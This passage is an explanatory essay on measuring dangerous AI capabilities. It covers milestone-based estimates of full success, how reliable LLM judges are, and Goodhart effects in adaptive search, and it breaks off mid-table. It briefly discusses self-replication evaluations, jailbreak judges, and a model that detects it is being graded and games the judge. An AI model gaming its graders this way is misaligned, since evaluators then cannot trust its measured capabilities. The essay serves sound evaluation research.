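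On 50 CAP tasks, the judge's verdicts on individual items matched people's 96% of the time, but that agreement is little evidence of how much each item should be worth or whether it should have been critical. Even a simple count of completed steps is open to interpretation. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI notes that evaluators can't tell from such a record whether a model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An evaluator might respond to missing cyber skill with better tools and to trouble sustaining a plan with a better scaffold.

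Evaluators can limit the effect of badly chosen weights by recording the result of every milestone in every run. They can then rank the same runs under several scoring rules with little extra work, or use the milestones to estimate the chance of full success. But changing the weights can't provide results for configurations the search never tried. If the search used its budget to refine A, there may be no record of what a better version of B could do.

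## Can milestone results reveal the chance of full success?

Milestone scores can guide a search, but people deciding whether to release a model want to know how likely the model is to finish the whole dangerous task. If the true chance is one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 10,000 full runs to expect one success. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such small chances with fewer full runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using tasks where they could measure the real success rate.

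### Multiplying the pass rates

The milestone method splits a task into steps that the system must complete in a fixed order. Evaluators start the system from a prepared state at each step, as if it had just completed all the earlier ones, and record how often it passes. They then multiply the pass rates:

P(full success) = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_K

K is the number of milestones, and q_j is the chance of passing milestone j after passing all the earlier ones.

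Suppose a task has four milestones and the system passes each one 10% of the time. The chance of full success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. With 100 attempts at each milestone, evaluators would see about ten passes per milestone, and multiplying the four pass rates would give an estimate that is typically off by about 64%. They would need about 24,000 full runs for the same precision. Even if every run stopped at its first failure, that would take about 27,000 milestone attempts, compared with 400 when each milestone is tested separately. Full runs need more attempts because 90% of them end at the first milestone and only one in 1,000 reaches the fourth.

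Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten short tasks, such as debugging a program or solving a trail of puzzles hidden in folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. Either GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 made 100 full runs at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The researchers chose tasks in which every step depends on the one before, which should favour the method.

The table compares the estimates with the results of the full runs. The upper limit is the top of the method's 97.5% confidence interval.

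| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs with every step right and in order | Full runs with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a script twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
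| Food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

When a run had to pass every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time. Two of those misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are small enough to be chance, because a success rate measured from 100 runs is accurate only to within several percentage points. The gaps of 40 points on the scavenger hunt and 35 on the freon task are far too large to be chance.

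Editing a script was the only task with rare successes, so it is closest to the cases the method is meant for. Even when the order mattered, the estimate was 0.1%, a tenth of the measured rate of 1%, although the measured rate comes from a single success. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven left poor work for the next stage to build on. When the team instead started the second milestone from a human-written solution, as Phuong and colleagues had done, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

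### Routes that nobody listed

The estimates were too low because the product counts only successes that follow the listed path. If the system in the four-milestone example also has a shortcut that works in 1% of runs, its real chance of success is about 1%, or 100 times the estimate. Running more attempts at each milestone would make this estimate more precise, but it would still miss the shortcut.

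The steps in some tasks have no natural order. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords, where a solver can fill in the answers in any order, and large programs with several bugs, where a programmer can start with any bug. They expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex.

UK AISI takes a more cautious approach with RepliBench, a set of tasks that test the component skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without human help. It treats failure on the components as evidence that a model can't replicate, but does not claim that passing them all guarantees success. The evidence from failure also depends on the components being necessary, since a model might replicate by a route that avoids the one it fails.

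### Starting states that are too good

The product can also be too high. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of a system that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when starting from clean code. The product predicts that it will complete all four in 41% of full runs. If it actually does so in 10%, something in the longer run is making the work harder. They measure the difference with a quantity called the horizon residual:

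residual = ln(predicted success rate / observed success rate)

The residual here is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4. A positive residual means the product was too high, and a negative one means it was too low. The scavenger hunt has a residual of about −0.7, so the error can go in either direction and evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every task.

The best evidence of overestimation comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss. It contains 100 chains of software bugs. Systems fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In 318 of 663 failures on later bugs, the same system had fixed the bug when it started from correct code.

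One possible cause is that a model's earlier mistakes lead it to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total and then altered the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

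But such models can still do worse when a task gets longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second reasoning model also did worse on the early steps of a longer chain. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A milestone that evaluators set as a short, separate task may therefore be easier than the same step within the full task.

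The product works well when a task has only one route and its starting states match the ones the system will reach, but hardly any dangerous tasks meet these conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a task that does, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs. The prompt gives the model the strategy, so the correct input and output of every step are known in advance. Researchers could estimate the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before paying for the full run.

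For other tasks, evaluators can start from states that the system reached itself. In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) pause a system partway through a simulated household task and copy its exact situation, including the history it can see. The system's success rate is then exactly the share of runs that reach such a state, multiplied by the share of those that it finishes. A search can't reuse these states across configurations, because each configuration reaches different ones. A weak configuration might get that far only on easy tasks, which would make its finishing rate look good. Evaluators would have to collect new starting states for every configuration, which is possible only if some of its runs get that far.

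### Measuring how much help a system needs

If the system fails every attempt at one milestone, its measured pass rate there is zero, and so is the product of the pass rates. Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method for this case, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluators sort them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the run continues from there.

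The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the system has received. A pick at rank i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of information. Turning the bits back into a probability gives:

P(full success) ≈ 1/(i_1(i_1 + 1)) × 1/(i_2(i_2 + 1)) × …

Here i_1 is the rank of the expert's pick at the first step, i_2 the rank at the second, and so on. A first-place pick multiplies the estimate by 1/2, a second-place pick by 1/6, and a third-place pick by 1/12.

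Even a perfect step halves the estimate. If a task has five steps and the first continuation is always good, the formula gives 1/32, or about 3%, although the system might succeed almost every time. Højmark and colleagues saw this in their doubling task, where the model had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on through eight milestones. The model succeeded in 96% of full runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%. Choosing the first continuation at all eight milestones would give the same figure, 1/256.

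The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real success rates. On the freon task, the estimate was 0.2% and the real rate was 91%. The averages left out runs that failed even with the expert's help, so they should, if anything, have been too high.

A correct formula would give a step a weight close to 1 when nearly all continuations make progress. The rank of the first useful continuation doesn't show whether nearly all do, because the top-ranked one may be useful by luck or because they all are.

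No formula can reliably convert a total number of bits into a chance of success, either. Suppose an easy task takes 5 bits of help and a hard one takes 20. Adding 15 trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing a short message, raises its total to 20 bits but barely changes its real success rate, which is still much higher than the hard task's.

The bits may still be useful for comparing models on the same tasks. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three Google models on ten challenges related to self-replication, such as installing a Bitcoin wallet. No model completed a challenge from start to finish.

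| Model | Milestones passed | Bits of expert help for all ten challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, but the bits are meaningless as probabilities. Gemma 2's total is about 1,246 bits per challenge, which would put its typical chance of success at one in 10^375. The method is also too slow for a search, because an expert has to read several continuations at every step of every run.

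### What does a record of failures rule out?

Without expert help, evaluators can use failures at milestones to put an upper limit on the chance of full success. On a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. The researchers calculated that the upper limit on the chance of success in a single full run was less than one in 2,700.

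However, an attacker may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied what a record without any successes, which they call a clean sheet, shows about repeated attempts. The value of a clean sheet depends on how much progress an attacker loses after each failure.

Under full reset, any failure sends the attacker back to the start, so success requires passing all the milestones in a row. Under full retention, the attacker keeps every milestone already passed and only has to retry the current one. Let p be the chance of passing each milestone, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts, where one attempt means one try at one milestone. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is roughly:

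- full reset: B × p^k
- full retention: (B × p)^k / k!

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk under full reset, but multiplies it by about 16 under full retention.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to a record in which a system failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. A system that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance (0.912^40) of failing all 40 tests, so the record can't rule out that pass rate at every milestone.

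At that rate, the chance of four passes in a row is 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. In B attempts, a sequence of four can end in B − 3 places, so under full reset the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. It slightly overstates the risk, and a more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts.

Under full retention, the attacker needs only four passes in total. The chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the record supports the 1% limit for only ten attempts. A system with the same pass rates would finish more than 99.9% of the time in 169 attempts. The same 40 failures are compatible with a risk below 1% or with near-certain success, depending on how much the attacker keeps after a failed attempt.

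More testing helps far less if the attacker keeps their progress:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered under full reset | Attempts covered under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest pass rate that the results can't rule out. Under full reset, four passes in a row at that rate become about 16 times less likely. Under full retention, doubling the tests only roughly doubles the number of attempts covered, so 160 failures cover only 37 attempts.

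Many real tasks fall between these extremes, with some points after which an attacker keeps the progress made so far. Someone who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, but may lose access to the network if a defender notices. An evaluator who doesn't know how much progress would survive a failure should use the limit for full retention, because assuming a full reset could greatly understate the risk.

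### Why can't the tests check their own assumption?

These limits hold only if the system cannot reach the goal without passing the milestones, and if its chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the second condition the transport assumption, because it carries results from the prepared states to the states that a system reaches by itself.

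The tests can't show whether the states a system reaches by itself are harder or easier than the prepared ones, because they only start from prepared states. Checking would require comparing pass rates at the same milestone from both kinds of starting state. A system that fails every attempt at the first milestone never reaches the later ones by itself, so it has no pass rates from its own states to compare.

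Later steps might well be easier when the system has completed the earlier ones itself. A system that has explored a network may have noticed details that the evaluators left out of the prepared state, and it may learn from its failures. ChainSWE suggests that systems more often make later work harder for themselves, which would leave the limit on the safe side. But that evidence comes from ordinary software repairs, and the assumption that later steps are no easier has to hold after every possible history, not just on average.

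The average pass rate at each milestone is not enough to work out the chance of full success. Suppose that in 10% of attacks the system hits on the right idea at the start and passes every milestone, while in the other 90% it passes none. If each milestone were tested in a fresh attack, the pass rate at each would be 10%. For a task with two milestones, multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the system succeeds in 10% of attacks because it always passes the second milestone when it passes the first. Testing the milestones separately can't reveal this connection.

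A search creates a similar problem. If evaluators record 40 failures with one configuration and a user later finds a better prompt or scaffold, the old pass rates are no longer an upper bound on what the system can do.

Evaluators can get some indirect evidence from easier, harmless tasks that the system sometimes completes. Zhao proves that final results alone often can't show whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint allows a direct test. On these tasks, evaluators could similarly compare pass rates from prepared states with pass rates from states the system reached itself. If the system passed more often from its own states, evaluators would have good reason to distrust the limit for the dangerous task. If it passed less often, the limit would be more believable, but the dangerous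 task might still differ from the harmless ones.

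## How well can a language model judge expert work?

Milestones can guide a search only if there is a way to tell whether a run has passed them. No program can check a research plan, an incident report or advice on a failed experiment, so evaluators usually ask a language model to grade such work.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

A judge can give each answer a single score, such as a mark from 0 to 100, or compare two answers to the same task and pick the better one. It can also apply a rubric, marking a list of specific items one at a time, or check whether an answer agrees with a reference answer written by an expert.

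The table shows what each form requires. The third column assumes a search that tries 16 configurations, as in the earlier example.

| Form | What experts prepare for each task | Verdicts per task | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Nothing | 16 | Many answers get the same mark |
| Comparison of two answers | Nothing | 120 to compare every pair | Cost, and sensitivity to the order of the answers |
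| Rubric with ten items | A list of what a good answer contains | 160 | No credit for merits that the list leaves out |
| Reference answer | A full solution | 16 | Fails good answers that differ from the reference |

Whichever form evaluators choose, they also need some answers that experts have graded, or they can't tell how good the judge is.

Reference answers take the most expert work because experts have to solve every task themselves. For a dangerous task, the solution would also be hazardous information that somebody has to keep secure. A rubric takes less work because an expert can often list what a good answer should contain without producing one. A language model can also write the rubric items, as in the checklist study described earlier.

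The search objective needs a separate grade for each outcome, so comparisons don't fit into it easily. An evaluator can work around this by comparing each new configuration with the best one so far and using the new one's share of wins as its score. This takes only 15 comparisons per task, but if a weak configuration wins by mistake, the search will measure every later candidate against it.

### Why can a judge agree with people and still choose badly?

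A common way to test a judge is to measure how well its scores correlate with trusted scores for the same answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a judge can do reasonably well on this test and still be poor at picking the best answer to a particular question. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores released with the dataset. The reference scores are themselves only a proxy for quality.

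The overall correlation was 0.47. Landesberg then calculated how much the judge would help if it chose one of the four answers:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)

Suppose the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90. GPT-5 recovered 21% of the gap between random and perfect choice, which in this example would mean an average of about 0.78. It picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

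Most of the correlation came from agreement about prompts. Some prompts produce good answers from every model and others produce poor ones, and a judge that notices this will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't distinguish between answers to the same prompt. To separate the two abilities, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The overall correlation then has two parts:

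r = √(b_J × b_R) × r_between + √(w_J × w_R) × r_within

Here b_J and b_R are the shares of variation in the judge's scores and the reference scores that lie between prompts, and w_J and w_R are the shares within prompts. The correlation between the judge's and the reference's prompt averages is r_between, and the correlation between their deviations from those averages is r_within.

In this dataset, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27. These figures imply that agreement within prompts contributed about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had given all four answers to each prompt the average of its scores for them, the overall correlation would have risen slightly, to about 0.48, but the scores would have been useless for choosing between answers to the same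 prompt.

An adaptive search gives every configuration the same tasks, so an easy task raises all their scores. Only differences between answers to the same task can change the ranking. However, the search averages over many tasks, so a weak judge is more useful in a search than for a single choice.

GPT-5 gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When the scores differed, it scored the better answer higher 68% of the time. At those rates, if configuration A gives a better answer than configuration B on all 100 tasks, GPT-5 would score A higher on about 22 tasks and B higher on about 11, and the search would almost always choose A. If A is better on 60 tasks and worse on 40, the expected totals are 18 for A and 15 for B, and the search would choose A only about two-thirds of the time.

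This calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different tasks are independent. A judge that scores longer answers higher makes the same error on every task, and averaging doesn't remove it.

The correlation also depends on how varied the test answers are. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. A search usually produces similar answers, because its later configurations are variations on earlier ones. Landesberg tested similar answers in a small pilot, where one model wrote all the answers to 24 prompts and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2%.

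### Does comparing answers directly help?

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which explains many of the ties. Landesberg therefore asked the same model which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one answer, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. It was right on 66% of pairs with the smallest gaps in quality and 94% of those with the largest.

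A search probably wouldn't gain as much from comparisons. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included one of the deliberately bad answers. In a stricter test with four answers and a token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Evaluators considering comparisons should therefore test both methods with the same token budget on answers like those their search will produce.

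### Pass-or-fail verdicts on harmful content

A judge's overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses to harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and the judge decides whether the model complied. Three people labeled every response, and Gao used the majority verdict as the gold label.

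One judge was a classifier trained for this purpose, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short instruction. In the table below, recall is the share of real successes that a judge recognizes. The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures, which also imply that people marked about 45% of the responses as harmful.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Responses marked harmful |
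|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 57% | 3% |

The success rate was 45% according to people's verdicts, so a judge that never marked anything as harmful would be right 55% of the time, and an accuracy of 57% is close to worthless. The judge with that accuracy had a precision of 89% but missed 94% of the successes. An evaluator who relied on it would report a success rate of 3%.

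A judge with low recall can still rank configurations correctly. If it missed the same fraction of every configuration's successes, the best configuration would score highest on average, though the search would need many more runs to detect the difference. But a judge may well miss more of one configuration's successes than another's, which could make the ranking wrong.

Gao used small open models and did not tune their instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's best models would do. The results still show that two judges can both have high precision on the same responses and produce very different success rates.

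### Judging research proposals

People can usually tell whether a response complies with a request, but they find it much harder to tell whether a research proposal is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both scores. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

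The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest matched them about 41% of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the labels 77% of the time.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them separately. Its accuracy was almost the same for comparisons (60%) and separate scores (58%). Models in this test gave scores to two decimal places, which should make ties rare. The small gap therefore suggests that the large gain in Landesberg's study came mainly from breaking ties rather than from reading two answers side by side.

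Swapping the order of the proposals also changed several models' stated preferences, by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that shifted most tended to score worst. Baig and colleagues had averaged each model's preferences over both orders, so the lower scores were not simply due to one unlucky ordering.

The pairs most relevant to a search are those in which both proposals answer the same prompt, and models did worse on these. According to the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right.

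The models seemed to favor proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite guidelines against focusing on this. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but the mistake could matter in a search because every configuration answers the same tasks and some will follow the wording more closely than others.

The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers who supplied the labels had discussed the proposals, whereas each model worked alone. When a commenter on LessWrong raised this, one of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that both people and models could do better with more time, and that web search could also help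 the models.

### Do stronger models make better judges?

Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 was the best judge by a wide margin, so a stronger model can judge much better. But general ability doesn't fully predict how the judges rank. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, recovered about twice as much of the possible gain as GPT-5 did in the main study, though on fewer prompts. A judge that shares the biases of the reference scores would look better than it is.

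Choosing a better judge can more than triple the recovery on everyday chatbot questions. But on research proposals, most of the models were recent and powerful and still did no better than guessing. Giving the models the researchers' scoring guidelines helped most of them. Adding examples of researchers' preferences helped only some, and the models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

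### Can a judge grade work that it couldn't do?

Evaluators often test the most capable model they have, so the judge may be no more capable than the system it grades. This is less of a problem when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In the SecRespond tests, three model judges using an expert-written checklist gave marks close to a security expert's, even though no model tested completed the task in full. The experts had already done much of the difficult work by listing what a good report should contain. A reference answer helps in the same way, because the judge only has to check whether two answers agree.

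However, a checklist or reference answer limits the standard to what the people who wrote it knew. If a system finds a better method than theirs, the judge may mark it wrong for being different. An evaluator looking for the worst a model could do needs to catch these cases, so experts should review some of the answers that fail a checklist but seem to use an unfamiliar approach.

Without a checklist or reference answer, the judge has to work out whether a plan would succeed. A judge that doesn't understand a plan might reject a sound one or accept a bad one that uses the right vocabulary, and the score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

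Being able to do a task doesn't guarantee good judgment about it either. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much compute for its experiments. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

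Opus 5.5 could see the result of each experiment and change course, while the models in TASTE had to predict from the text alone which proposal experts would value. The two tests used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of seeing results. But a judge in a search is usually in the same position as the models in TASTE. For example, it has to judge a laboratory procedure from the plan, without seeing whether the procedure worked.

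### How much accuracy can anyone measure?

Expert disagreement limits how accurate a judge can appear. Suppose two experts each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If two experts agree 77% of the time, the probability a that each picks the truly better proposal is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match one expert's labels only about 87% of the time. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the truly better proposal about 64% of the time.

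Noisier labels put a much lower limit on a judge's measured accuracy. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers in TASTE agreed on only 53% of pairs. At that rate, even a perfect judge would score about 62%, which would be hard to distinguish from random guessing on a small benchmark. The rate at which GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts also looks much better when compared with the rate at which experts agreed with one another, which was only slightly higher.

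The assumption of independent mistakes is optimistic, because experts with similar training may share a wrong belief. They then agree often, and their labels are less reliable than the agreement rate suggests. A judge that has learned the shared belief can match those labels more often than a perfect judge would. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would finish the laboratory trial, so a panel of them might have agreed that beginners could follow a written plan when they could not.

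Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why their researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time and clearer writing could reduce disagreements like these. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle. Another 21% would persist even after an experiment, because they came from different views about how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count.

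Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals and the researcher who supplied the label was strongly confident. It was 83%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, for the 50 benchmark pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. Much of this improvement comes from leaving out close calls, since the proposals in every benchmark pair differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. The configurations in a search often differ by much less, so experts would probably agree on fewer of the comparisons a judge has to make there.

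## Why does harder search make an imperfect score less trustworthy?

A judge that scores most answers correctly will still score some too high, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring answers will tend to keep those. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

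### Four ways for a score to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical link between a goal and its proxy when somebody optimizes the proxy. It describes four kinds, and all of them can occur in a search for dangerous capabilities.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a score reflects true quality plus ordinary error, so choosing high scores also means choosing favourable errors. If fifteen configurations are equally good, one will still score highest, perhaps because its runs happened to go well.

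Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches configurations unlike any that people used to check the score. For example, a judge may have learned that longer reports are better, which is roughly true of ordinary reports but not of one padded to 200 pages. The relationship between the score and real success can also change past some point. On a simulated network, every step brings an attacker closer to the goal, but on a real one, a security team might notice the attack after the tenth step and make the remaining steps worthless.

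In causal Goodhart, someone changes a thing that correlates with success but doesn't cause it. For example, if skilled systems tend to keep careful notes, a judge that rewards careful notes will rank ordinary configurations fairly well. But if the search then adds "keep careful notes" to the prompt, the score rises while the skill stays the same.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. One example is a developer who tunes a model to fail the particular tasks in a test, which METR worries about. Another would be a model that detects that a judge is grading it and tailors its answers to score well with that judge.

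The first two kinds can occur when someone only selects among existing options, while the causal kind requires someone to intervene. An adaptive search both selects and intervenes, because it ranks old configurations and writes new ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests dropping regressional Goodhart from the taxonomy because it is just the expected, unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) keeps it but considers it the easiest kind to correct. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp. Regressional error is the natural place to start because its size can be calculated.

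### How much of the winner's lead is real?

Suppose the true quality of configurations follows a normal distribution, and each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error:

score = true quality + error

If true quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, their variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 configurations should be about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, above average.

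To find how much of that is real, multiply it by the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality:

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

Here the share is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 1.8 above average. That is still better than picking a configuration at random, which would give an average one in expectation, but a search using a perfect score would have found one 2.5 above average. An evaluator who believed the imperfect score would report an advantage twice as large as the real one.

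A harder search makes the score overstate the winner's true quality by more. With 10,000 configurations, the winner scores about 5.4 and its true quality is about 2.7, so the overstatement grows from 1.8 to 2.7. The score also becomes less useful for choosing among the finalists. Its correlation with true quality is 0.71 across all configurations, but only about 0.30 within the top 1%.

The real share can also shrink during an adaptive search, as the configurations become more alike in true quality while the errors stay the same size. If the standard deviation of true quality halves, the real share falls from 50% to 20%.

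Rerunning the winner on fresh tasks, as HarnessFlow does, removes the error due to luck but not the error due to a judge's lasting biases.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options that are all equally good, so the winner's lead is entirely luck. On average, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, about 2 with 30, and 2.5 with 100.

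Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. In corrected figures that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, the disappointment is 0.54 when three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much the options vary, which pulls high estimates down. This can change which configuration wins only when some scores are noisier than others. Otherwise it changes only the score an evaluator reports. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of coins, one of which is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain random errors and range from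 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. Similarly, a search that gives some configurations only a few runs can select a worse configuration because its score is noisier.

To apply the correction, an evaluator must know how large the errors are. Repeated runs show how much luck contributes, but estimating the judge's own errors requires gold labels.

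### How do false positives swamp rare successes?

Pass-or-fail verdicts have a similar problem, and it is most severe when true successes are rare. Let p be the chance that a trial truly succeeds, t the chance that the grader recognizes a success, and f the chance that it passes a failure. Then:

precision = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the system succeeds in 0.1% of trials, and the grader passes 90% of successes and 1% of failures. Out of 100,000 trials, 100 succeed and the grader passes 90 of them. It also passes 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 90 of the 1,089 trials it passes are successes, a precision of about 8%.

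Now suppose an evaluator runs 500 trials and reports that the system can do the task if the grader passes any of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one positive verdict is 1 − (1 − 0.01089)^500, or 99.6%. The chance that at least one trial truly succeeds is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. A system that could never succeed would still get at least one positive verdict 99.3% of the time, so the report would be almost no evidence that the system can do the task.

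The table changes one rate at a time.

| Rates | Precision | Any positive verdict in 500 trials | Any true success in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
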